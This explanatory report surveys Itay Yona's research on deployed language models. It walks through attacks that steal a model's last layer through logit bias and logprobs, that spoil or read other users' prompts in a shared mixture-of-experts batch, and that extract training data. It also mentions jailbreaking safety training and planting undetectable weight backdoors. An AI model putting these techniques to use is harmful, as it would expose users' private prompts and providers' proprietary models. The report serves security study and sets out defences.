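# Itay Yona's research on the security of deployed language models

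## Who Itay Yona is and what his research covers

Itay Yona researches the security of language models and interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. He did much of his published work at Google DeepMind, which he has since left. The security papers he co-wrote there study deployed language models as computer systems that outsiders may attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of two OpenAI models by sending them queries. Other papers describe how one user's request can change the answer to another's, and how Google hardens its Gemini models against instructions hidden in data. People give these services their email, documents and code, and the companies that run them keep the models as trade secrets, so both are harmed if an outsider with an account can obtain more than the answers to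 their own questions.

Yona did nearly all of this work as part of a team. He is listed eleventh of fourteen authors on the model-stealing paper, so its findings belong to the whole group.

His background combines computer security with neuroscience. The AI Security Forum's *Speakers* page for a 2025 event in Tel Aviv credits him with research on language-model security at Google DeepMind and at AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company. It also lists his part in the model-stealing work, which won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, and an analysis in the journal *Science* of neural tuning curves, which plot how strongly a nerve cell responds to different stimuli. A paper from March 2025 still lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, but in a funding proposal from the same year, *Sustaining and Scaling a Grassroots Research Collective for Neural Network Interpretability*,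 Yona calls himself "ex-DeepMind". The latest evidence of his position is from April 2026, when *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) listed his affiliation as MentaLeap.

Yona founded MentaLeap, an Israeli interpretability research community, around 2022 as a small reading group. In his funding proposal, he wrote that it had grown to more than 500 members in three years and had held over 40 reading sessions. The AI Security Forum puts its size at "over 300 scholars". At the time of the proposal, a $40,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, had funded MentaLeap for 18 months and was about to run out. Yona wanted money for a part-time coordinator, a legal structure, computing power and travel to conferences.

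### A reverse engineer's view of neural networks

The proposal is one of the few public statements Yona has made on his own. In it, he argues more for the community than for the science. He presents the group's mix of AI researchers, neuroscientists and security experts as its strength, and warns that a lack of funds could stall research "at a critical time for AI interpretability and safety". He does not explain there why interpretability should make models safer.

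A fuller record of Yona's thinking is a set of notes that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, took during a call with him. Nanda posted them as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the Alignment Forum copy is dated 26 December 2022. The wording is Nanda's, but he credits the insights to Yona and takes responsibility for any mistakes.

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its machine code, without the source code its programmers wrote. Program files run to many megabytes, and according to Nanda's notes, an expert never tries to translate all of it. The expert runs the program on many inputs, guesses how a sensible programmer would have built it, and looks for the few facts that would distinguish one guess from another. For example, code that decompresses images needs a great deal of floating-point multiplication,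 which is rare in most other code. If the routines that load images call a block full of such multiplications, that block is very likely the decompression code, and it becomes worth reading line by line only at that point. Beginners go wrong by tracing every variable from the bottom up and never stopping.

The notes also touch on side channels, which are unintended ways a system's workings reveal information. For example, some password checks compare one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. These checks take slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right, so an attacker who can time them precisely enough can find the password character by character.

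The notes record one large difference between reverse engineering software and interpreting neural networks. Software represents its inputs in standard, well-known formats, whereas most of the work in studying a network is finding out how it represents anything. Florian Magin, who had worked in reverse engineering for about seven years, also objected in a comment that modern reverse engineering is feasible only because tools developed over decades have automated the routine parts. That seems right, and it weakens the advice to skip the details. An expert can skip details that a tool has already sorted out, but interpretability had no comparable tools in 2022.

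The forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* makes the security argument that Yona's proposal leaves out. It starts with a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed how to doctor a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Thompson's compiler put a backdoor, or secret entrance, into the login program and copied the same trick into every new compiler it built. The source code looked clean, and only someone able to read the machine code could find the backdoor. The post argues that a neural network is machine code for which no source ever existed, so anyone who can alter its weights, the numbers that training sets, can plant a backdoor that nobody will notice until someone learns to reverse-engineer networks. The post cites work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors. That work also gives reason to doubt that reverse-engineering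 would expose every backdoor, because some of those it constructs stay hidden even from a defender who has the weights.

### How a hosted model answers a request

A reverse engineer would first ask what goes into the system and what comes out. For example, a user sends the text "The capital of France is" to a hosted model through an API, the interface that outside programs use to reach the model. The service splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model computes an internal vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. This example uses a width of two, although commercial models have widths in the thousands, and the vector at the last token is (2, 1).

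The model's last layer, the projection matrix, turns this vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The matrix has one row per possible token. Say there are only three:

| Next token | Row of the matrix | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 86.7% |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 11.7% |
| the | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 1.6% |

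To convert logits to probabilities, the system raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. To pick a token, greedy sampling always takes the most likely one, "Paris", while random sampling takes "Lyon" about 12% of the time. Most commercial services use some form of random sampling because it gives more varied text. The system appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

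The user normally sees only the finished text. Some APIs also return logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities (about −0.14 for "Paris" here), and some accept a logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of tokens the user names. The provider's hardware usually processes requests in batches, groups that may include requests from different users, because that makes better use of expensive chips.

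An outsider who can use a model only through its API has black-box access. White-box access means also having the weights, which makes it possible to read and change every vector in the computation. An attacker on a commercial model usually has only black-box access. The company that runs the model has white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model.

### Reading and repairing the inside

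Yona's interpretability papers use white-box access. The clearest case is *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Yona, Shumailov and colleagues studied why certain language models, when asked to repeat one word over and over, do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Milad Nasr and colleagues had reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, prompted this way, sometimes gave out passages of its training data. The 2025 paper traces the drift to attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in a weighted mix of itself and the vectors before it. Models place a very large share of that weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it appears to help models write fluently. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the first attention layer mixes into each token's vector mostly tokens other than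 itself. The first token has no others before it, so its vector mixes only with itself, which makes it distinguishable from later tokens. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the vector, which then draws heavy attention in later layers. A long run of one word has the same effect, since a token preceded by a thousand copies of itself also mixes in almost nothing else. The paper includes a proof that, as the repetitions grow, the vector of the last copy approaches that of the word standing alone. When the team set the output of the sink neurons to zero, the oversized vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeats, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce both.

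The number of repetitions needed ranged from 450 in the first Llama model to 4,000 in Llama 3. A filter that blocks long repetitions would not be a complete defence, because Yona and colleagues found that different tokens that rely on the same part of the attention layer can also trigger the sink. Their repair stores the neuron's value at the second token, where normally no sink forms, and writes that value over every later position, so that only the true first token can become a sink. The repair had little effect on scores on five standard benchmarks. The largest drop was 1.83 percentage points, for the first Llama model on a test of truthfulness, and some scores rose. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which is fair for the Llama models, but Mistral's model scored lower on all five tests, by about a point at most.

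It is still unclear how a misplaced sink leads a model to give out training data, which is the most important question for security. The paper's main example of a leak, from an open model called Pythia, is a loose paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing, and a paraphrase is weak evidence of memorisation.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which has Yona among its nine authors, measures memorisation by how many attempts an attacker would need to extract a training text. The usual test gives a model the start of the text and checks whether greedy sampling produces the rest word for word, but real users can try many times with random sampling. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. One passage that the greedy test missed had q = 16.2%,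 so fourteen attempts would give a more than 90% chance of extracting it. Of 10,000 emails from the training data of a mid-sized Pythia model, 1.3% were extractable by the greedy test and up to 9.04% by the new measure.

That upper figure assumes an attacker who can make a very large number of attempts. For someone limited to a handful, the old test can overstate the danger. When extraction must have at least a 50% chance of success, the rate under the new measure reached the greedy rate only after 17 attempts. To check that the model was not producing the right words by luck, Hayes and colleagues also tested it on emails it had never seen, which it reproduced far less often. In copyright research, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the measure to whole books.

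Developers might try to remove knowledge that a model should not have learned, a procedure known as unlearning. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot prevent users from accessing a capability, because they can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In their harmless example, a model that has forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, size and stripes can reason about tigers again once a user tells it that a tiger is a big striped cat. Removing cats and stripes as well would damage its knowledge of zebras. They conclude that developers still need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to have limits too. The paper reports no experiments, but its argument is hard to dispute for any model that learns well from its prompt.

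Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2026) showed in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that users can circumvent the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, including in commercial systems. Yona's research also covers privacy. ML Anthology's page *Yona, Itay* lists a 2025 journal paper, with thirteen authors, on what an AI assistant should disclose when it fills in forms for someone.

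In the most recent of the interpretability papers, Yona and colleagues studied where a model stores what it has learned about a particular person or place. They searched for "entity cells", single neurons that respond consistently to one name across many different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the best candidates for 198 of 200 well-known names were in the first six layers. For 131 of the 200 names, suppressing the candidate neuron damaged the model's answers about that name but barely affected its answers about others. The team also replaced the name with an X in 109 questions that the model could already answer, then switched on the matching neuron. The start of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for a different name. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings,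 acronyms and foreign-language forms of a name. The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models the team tried.

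## Recovering the last layer of a production model

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider with an ordinary account could recover the last layer, or projection matrix, of a commercial language model. Their attack starts at the output, whereas most earlier methods for copying a network's exact weights started at the input and worked only on small, simple networks. The attack cost about four dollars on the smallest OpenAI model the team tried.

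### Why the answers reveal the width

The model computes the logits for a prompt by multiplying the projection matrix W by a hidden vector. W has l rows and h columns, where l is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and h is the hidden dimension. In practice l is much larger than h. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192. Each list of l logits is therefore computed from a hidden vector of only h numbers.

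A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how an attacker can work out the width from the logits. Suppose one prompt gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt gives (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first answer plus three times the second. In every answer, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is the first minus the second. However many prompts the attacker sends, no more than two of the answers will be linearly independent, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two.

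On a real model, the attacker collects logits for more than h random prompts and applies singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a size, called its singular value. In exact arithmetic, only h of these values would be nonzero. Because computers round numbers, the rest are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for where the values drop most sharply.

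Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and measured the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack measured 757 instead of 768. The model's hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts also showed only 757 directions in use. All 768 appeared at higher numerical precision, but the vectors had very small components along about a dozen of them. The attack therefore measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers chose.

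### What stays unknown

The attacker can also recover W from the same answers, with one ambiguity. In the toy model, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible h-by-h matrix G, replacing W with W·G and each hidden vector v with G⁻¹·v gives the same logits, because W·G times G⁻¹·v equals W times v. The attacker therefore obtains W·G without knowing G. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can find W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

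For the smallest Llama model, W contains about 131 million numbers and G about 17 million, so the attacker is missing roughly 13% of the information needed to determine W. To measure success, the team chose the G that best aligned their result with the true weights and computed the remaining error. It was below 0.001 for all six open models, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

### Getting logits from an API that hides them

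None of the commercial APIs the team knew of returned full logits. OpenAI's returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let users add a logit bias of between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens. Together, these features were enough to carry out the attack without full logits.

A large bias B on an unlikely token i pushes it into the top five, where the attacker can see its logprob, y_i. The attacker also sees the logprob y_R of a reference token R, usually the model's own first choice. Each logprob equals the token's logit, plus any bias, minus a correction that makes the probabilities add up to one. That correction is the same for every token in the answer, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one logprob from the other:

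z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Here z_R and z_i are the original logits. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with minus B, which contradicts their own definition of a logprob. In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", "Paris" had a logit of 5 and "the" had a logit of 1, a gap of 4. A bias of 10 lifts "the" to 11, so the logprobs differ by 5 − 11 = −6. Adding 10 gives the true gap of 4, while subtracting 10, as in the printed formula, gives −16. The layers the team recovered matched the real ones, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

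An attacker who sees five logprobs per query and uses one as the reference learns four logits. Finding a width of 2,048 takes about 2,048 prompts and the logits of about 2,048 tokens for each, or roughly a million queries. The team also found that they could cover several prompts with one query by biasing one token so strongly that the model repeats it, then reading four logits after every repetition.

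### Results on OpenAI's models

The team attacked five OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

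OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths because those models were still in service. According to the notes to the paper's results table, the team ran the full layer attack only on ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three models, although one sentence in the paper describes the attack as working on all five. The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 is therefore an estimate, and it applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

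Withholding the GPT-3.5 widths achieved little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries costing less than $1,000. It also showed that the pattern in a model's logits can be used to identify which model produced an answer and to detect updates to that model.

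### Yona's part in the paper

Yona is named as an author only in the updated preprint of July 2024. The first version of the paper, which Carlini and colleagues posted on 11 March 2024, has thirteen authors, and he is not one of them. The same thirteen names appear in the official ICML proceedings and in the list of best papers in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024).

Carlini and colleagues explain the difference in the conference version, where they thank Yona for extending some of the results in Appendix H and refer readers to the updated preprint for that work. The goal of the appendix is to reduce the ambiguity in W. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape shows how strongly W stretches in each direction.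 An attacker who can fit the ellipsoid can rule out the doubled W of the toy example, because the halved hidden vectors would have the wrong length. Only an unknown rotation (or reflection) remains, which reduces the number of unknowns from h² to about h²/2.

The conference version only outlines this method for a simple form of rescaling, and the team did not test it on any of the models in the paper. The updated preprint extends it to LayerNorm, a common form of rescaling that also shifts the vector, and reports that it works on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. Only this extension can be credited to Yona specifically, because the attack on OpenAI's models was already in the version without him.

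The ellipsoid method is far too slow for large models, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model twice as wide takes 64 times as long. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated that at OpenAI's September 2025 prices an attacker would pay about $1,000 for the necessary answers from babbage-002 and about $150,000 for those from gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they extrapolated that the fitting alone would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warn against reading much into the exact figure.

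They used this difficulty to identify models. Anyone who knows a model's ellipsoid can check with little computation whether a set of logprobs lies on it, but an outsider would find it extremely hard to fake logprobs that do. In tests with four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. If a company denied that its model had produced a harmful answer, a trusted third party holding the ellipsoid could check, provided someone had kept the logprobs.

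### Disclosure and defences

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They had a working attack in November and notified the vulnerable services they knew of in December. After a 90-day waiting period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team published eight days later. OpenAI had approved the extraction from its models in advance, and the team deleted the data afterwards.

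Both companies chose to restrict queries that combine logit bias with logprobs. Users keep each feature but can no longer freely steer a model and measure its confidence in the same request. The paper discusses several other defences:

- Removing logit bias altogether would stop every version of the attack in the paper. Developers would lose a tool that they use to control a model's output, for example to keep it to a fixed format. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so its models were not vulnerable.
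- A list of banned tokens could replace logit bias. Users could still block words, but they could not make a word slightly more or less likely.
- A provider could limit the number of biased queries per prompt or look for suspicious patterns. Both approaches can require it to track queries across all its users, which creates a privacy risk.
- Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, and it also makes the model's answers less useful.
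- Engineers could pad the last layer with extra dimensions of faint random noise. The team made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way. The padding misleads an attacker about the width with little effect on the model's predictions.

Noise may also protect the layer's weights better than its width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing noise to a toy model of width 64. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the correct width at every level tested. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a more targeted defence, which alters the logits to disrupt the attack's estimate of the width.

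The restriction that Google and OpenAI chose makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because logit bias alone is enough. Suppose an API returns only the chosen token, using greedy sampling, and "Paris" has a logit of 5 while "Lyon" has 3. With a bias of 1 on "Lyon", the model still answers "Paris", and with a bias of 3 it answers "Lyon". The attacker keeps halving the interval between these biases to find where the answer changes, which is at 2, the gap between the two logits. This takes about ten queries per logit. A better version, which adjusts many tokens at once, needs 3.7, compared with a quarter of a query when logprobs are also available. Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as ten times cheaper with both features. At that ratio, recovering the layer of the more expensive GPT-3.5 model would have cost around $80,000, which a rival company could easily afford.

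*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) confirms that the slower method can also recover weights. Using only logit bias and the tokens the model chooses, the attack recovers the complete output layer of a small pretrained model, up to the usual unknown matrix. It also recovers the original logits, whereas earlier attacks could find only the differences between them. The output layer had just 512 rows and 64 columns, so the result does not show what the attack would cost on a commercial model.

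### What the APIs allow in 2026

OpenAI's API reference still describes both logit bias and logprobs, with the same bias range of −100 to 100, but support varies by model and is patchy for reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for five alternative tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed when asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. These reported differences look more like uneven engineering than a deliberate defence.

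In July 2025, more than a year after responding to the attack, Google began offering logprobs for Gemini models through its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Its newest models no longer return them. When a user asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the feature was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models do not provide logprobs. The reply gave no reason, so the change may have nothing to do with model stealing. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

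Providers have other reasons to be careful with logits. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on only the 20 highest logits, about as many as some commercial APIs have exposed. With as few as 100 examples, the classifiers did better than chance at recovering information that a user might reasonably expect to stay hidden.

### How much one layer matters

The projection matrix cannot produce text without the rest of the model. Its width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, which companies often keep secret, and knowing the matrix might make other attacks easier. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. Their stated aim was to show that an outsider could steal even one part of a large commercial model exactly, and they succeeded.

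The researchers knew of no way to reach the next layer. The attack depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, but earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, which break the simple relationship between answers and dimensions. Khilar argues that the obstacle is more basic than a missing technique, because very different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In one toy model whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, changing 87.5% of the numbers in an inner weight matrix could leave every output unchanged. This is a good argument against recovering the exact weights, at least in a model like that one, but it is less reassuring for a company worried about a working copy, which doesn't need the numbers that never affect the output.

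Distillation, training one model on the answers of another, aims to produce such a working copy. It needs neither logprobs nor logit bias, so none of the API changes of 2024 prevent it. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack threatens developers more than distillation does. For now, distillation looks like the greater threat, because it can transfer useful abilities, unlike the recovery of a single layer. Its cost may limit that threat, since the team thought in 2024 that distilling a model would generally be no cheaper than training a new one.

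## Attacks between users who share a batch

Two other papers that Yona co-wrote in 2024 describe how one customer could attack another when the provider processes their requests in the same batch. The first attack spoils the victim's answer, and the second reveals the victim's prompt to the attacker. Both attacks depend on mixture of experts, a design that has become standard for very large language models.

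### How one request can affect another

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token goes through the same weights. The hardware computes many users' tokens at once, but each result depends only on its own request, apart from small rounding differences. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes research from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that services return slightly different results for the same prompt mainly because the batch size changes with demand.

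A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several smaller networks called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token, so it needs only about 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

Some experts receive far more tokens than others, and the other chips then sit idle until the busiest one finishes. Many systems therefore limit how many tokens from a batch each expert may process, and this limit is called the expert's capacity. Once an expert is full, the system either sends the next token to a less suitable expert or drops it. A dropped token stays in the text, but its vector moves on to the next layer without the expert's contribution.

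There are two common ways to fill the places. Token-choice routing goes through the tokens in order and assigns each to its highest-scoring experts. Expert-choice routing ranks all the tokens in the batch separately for each expert and gives the places to those with the highest scores. Under expert choice, each expert has this many places:

K = B × L × γ / N

Each expert has K = B × L × γ / N places for tokens, where B is the number of sequences in the batch, L the length of the longest one, γ the average number of experts per token and N the number of experts. With 32 sequences of 40 tokens, γ = 1 and eight experts, K = 32 × 40 × 1 / 8 = 160. The eight experts have 1,280 places in total, as many as there are tokens, but several experts may process one token while none processes another. If the 32 sequences come from 32 users, whether one user's token gets a place depends on what the other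 31 have sent.

### Spoiling another user's answer

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, attacked token-choice routing that limits each expert's capacity. Suppose a batch contains two requests of two tokens each, and the router picks the same expert for all four tokens, but that expert can process only two. The first request fills the expert's capacity, so the system drops both tokens of the second. An attacker can try to cause this by sending text that fills the experts the victim's request needs.

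The paper assumes a powerful attacker who writes every request in the batch except the victim's, puts the victim's request last, and can keep trying with the same victim. The attacker also sees the model's logits but doesn't need its weights.

Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so this attack does not work on it. For the test, the team added a limit of 38 places per expert and used a batch of eight requests with 12 tokens each. The victim's prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", and the model's most likely next token was "2". The team filled the other seven requests with random tokens, then repeatedly replaced some of them and kept the changes that reduced the lead of "2". After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places of one expert. The only victim token that had used this expert lost its place, and the model's most likely next token became "1".

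Even before the attack, the model only narrowly favored "2", giving it a probability of 25.9% against about 20% for "1", probably because this version of Mixtral had not been trained to follow instructions. With random sampling, it would have missed "2" about three times in four without any attacker. Hayes and colleagues call the setting a toy one and warn that such a small capacity would almost certainly harm answers to longer prompts.

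The attack worked when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens and failed at 50% or more. It also failed when the victim's request came first in the batch. The same hostile requests made the model answer one of two other sums incorrectly. The team treats this as anecdotal evidence that an attacker might not need to know the victim's exact prompt. With access to the weights, the team could also block a chosen expert. In a test with 20 places per expert, the attack shut out all six of the victim's tokens that had been using the chosen expert after 28 rounds of search.

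Removing the capacity limit stops the attack completely but loses the limit's savings in memory and computation. The team also tried shuffling the order of requests in the batch, increasing each expert's capacity, and picking experts at random in proportion to their scores. The attack failed against each of these defences, but this is weak evidence that they work, because the attack used a crude random search and the team did not adapt it to them. For sensitive requests, the team suggests running the model on two different batch orders and comparing the answers, which roughly doubles the computation.

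### Reading another user's prompt

Eight months later, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that dropped tokens can also reveal what another user wrote, this time in models that use expert-choice routing.

The attack tests one guess at a time. Suppose an expert has a single place left, the victim's next token has a score of 0.60 for that expert, and the attacker already knows the text before it. The attacker sends the same text followed by a guess at the next token. If the guess is right, the model performs the same computation on both tokens and gives them the same score. The system then has to break the tie, and it does so by their order in the batch. The attacker tries both orders:

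| Score of the guessed token | Attacker's request first | Victim's request first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (wrong guess) | Guess gets the place | Guess gets the place |
| 0.50 (wrong guess) | Victim's token gets it | Victim's token gets it |
| 0.60 (right guess) | Guess gets the place | Victim's token gets it |

Only a correct guess gains or loses its place when the order changes. The attacker never sees the victim's output, but losing the place changes the attacker's own output, which confirms the guess. The attacker then adds the guessed token to the known text and guesses the next one. The password checks in Nanda's notes have the same weakness.

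An attacker who already suspects what the whole prompt says can check the guess with only two queries, because the last token's vector depends on all the tokens before it. This check also avoids most of the computation described below. An attacker could use it to find out whether a particular document or form letter has passed through the service.

Yona and colleagues used the 1,000 most common English words as secret messages and recovered 996 of them in full, and 4,833 of 4,838 characters overall. The attack averaged about 100 queries to the target model per character. It worked best with 160 places per expert, as in the calculation above. The team had to try all eight experts to get above 99%.

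These figures come from a much simplified system. The team attacked the first two layers of Mixtral, which they had modified to use expert-choice routing, a method Mixtral doesn't normally use. The attacker chose among 27 characters, the lowercase letters and the space, whereas the real vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If the number of queries grew in proportion, each token would take more than 100,000 queries, although a language model could reduce this by suggesting likely guesses to try first. The team also rounded the router's scores to five decimal places so that ties would occur. The attacker had white-box access, controlled the order of the batch, and could include the same victim's message in repeated batches. The tie-breaking rule was specific to one software library running on GPUs, and on CPUs the same function handled ties inconsistently.

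The amount of computation is another obstacle. With more than one layer, a dropped token affects later layers too, so the attacker has to work out which experts processed the guess before interpreting a changed output. Each expert in each layer either processes a token or doesn't, which gives 2^(layers × experts) possible paths. That is 2^16, or 65,536, for two layers of eight experts, and 2^256, far too many to search, for all 32 layers of Mixtral. The team saved time by checking only paths that differed from an initial estimate in at most four of the 16 choices, but they do not claim that this makes the attack practical on deeper models.

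Yona and colleagues say that the attack is currently infeasible against real systems. They expect it to improve, and suggest that targeting the last mixture-of-experts layer might remove the need to search paths. The experiment is good evidence that expert-choice routing can leak a prompt, but we can infer little from it about how much a real attacker could recover from a commercial service.

Their main defence is to keep each user's data independent of everyone else's in the batch. This removes the cause of the leak, but the provider can no longer balance the experts' work across all users at once. They also suggest adding randomness to the capacity, the batch order, the input or the routing. This is easier to do, but random routing sometimes sends tokens to worse experts, and an attacker with enough queries might be able to average out some of the randomness.

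### How current models route tokens

The attack on prompts requires expert choice, which well-known open models don't use. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that write one token at a time, such as Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, all use token choice. The reasons seem to be technical rather than security-related. Expert choice ranks tokens against one another, and a model that is still writing has no later tokens to rank. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) adds that expert choice gives tokens unequal amounts of computation and leaks information about future tokens. The models in that paper use token choice and never drop a token.

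Expert choice could still return. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once, so they avoid the problem of missing later tokens, and Zhang and colleagues argue that expert choice suits them better. In their training runs, it performed 52.1 trillion operations per second on each chip, compared with 24.9 trillion for token choice with no capacity limit. Training figures are only a rough guide to the cost of serving users, but a twofold difference gives providers a strong reason to use expert choice. A provider that ranked tokens from different users together would reintroduce the side channel.

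Without a capacity limit, nothing is dropped, but crowding an expert makes everyone in the batch wait. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, sent prompts that repeat a single token, which the router keeps sending to the same few experts. On clusters of eight chips, this increased the time that users in the same batch waited for their first token by 20% to 148%. After surveying 139 popular model configurations, the team concluded that nearly all current designs are susceptible. The delay depends partly on luck, because the attacker can't choose which experts become crowded, and the work stays balanced if those experts are on different chips.

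Some engineers are now making routing depend on the batch again, for speed. In models such as Qwen3, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, but a batch of 16 tokens can be expected to need about 82 different ones, and loading their weights takes most of the time. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 need 62% and 95% of the experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token its first few experts and fills the remaining places only with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. This cut time in the expert layers by 39% on one Qwen3 model and 15% on a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) goes further by capping the total number of experts loaded for a batch.

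With these methods, the experts that process one user's token depend partly on what other users have sent, which breaks the independence that Yona and colleagues recommend. The guaranteed experts in Oncescu and colleagues' method limit the damage to quality but don't restore that independence. To turn this dependence into an attack, someone would still have to show that its effect is large and regular enough to read.

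Routing choices are worth protecting even when users can't influence one another's. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages using only the list of experts that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had used. Ordinary customers don't see that list, but a dishonest company hosting part of the model might. *MoEcho* (2025) describes hardware side channels that expose how many tokens each expert processes.

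### Leaks through shared rounding

Dense models can also leak information across a batch. To save memory and time, many services quantize the numbers inside a model, which means rounding them to a small set of evenly spaced values. Some services calculate the spacing from the largest and smallest numbers in the whole batch. With 8-bit rounding, an attacker's numbers that run from −1 to 1 give steps of about 0.008, but if a victim's numbers in the same batch run from −4 to 4, the steps grow to about 0.031 and the attacker's output changes slightly.

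Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, used this to recover 99.6% to 100% of another user's tokens on three small models. They tried candidate tokens in order of likelihood until one reproduced the change in their own output. Like the attack on OpenAI's last layer, this one uses logprobs, but it needs only the logprob of the most likely token. The largest model had 135 million parameters, each batch held only two requests, and the accuracy figures exclude runs longer than four hours. On a real service, the team found that logprobs for the same prompt varied between queries, which could hide the signal.

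Shared scales are the default in one quantization mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and in tools from PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. Using a separate scale for each token removes the leak, and Foerster and colleagues say it is also more accurate and can be faster.

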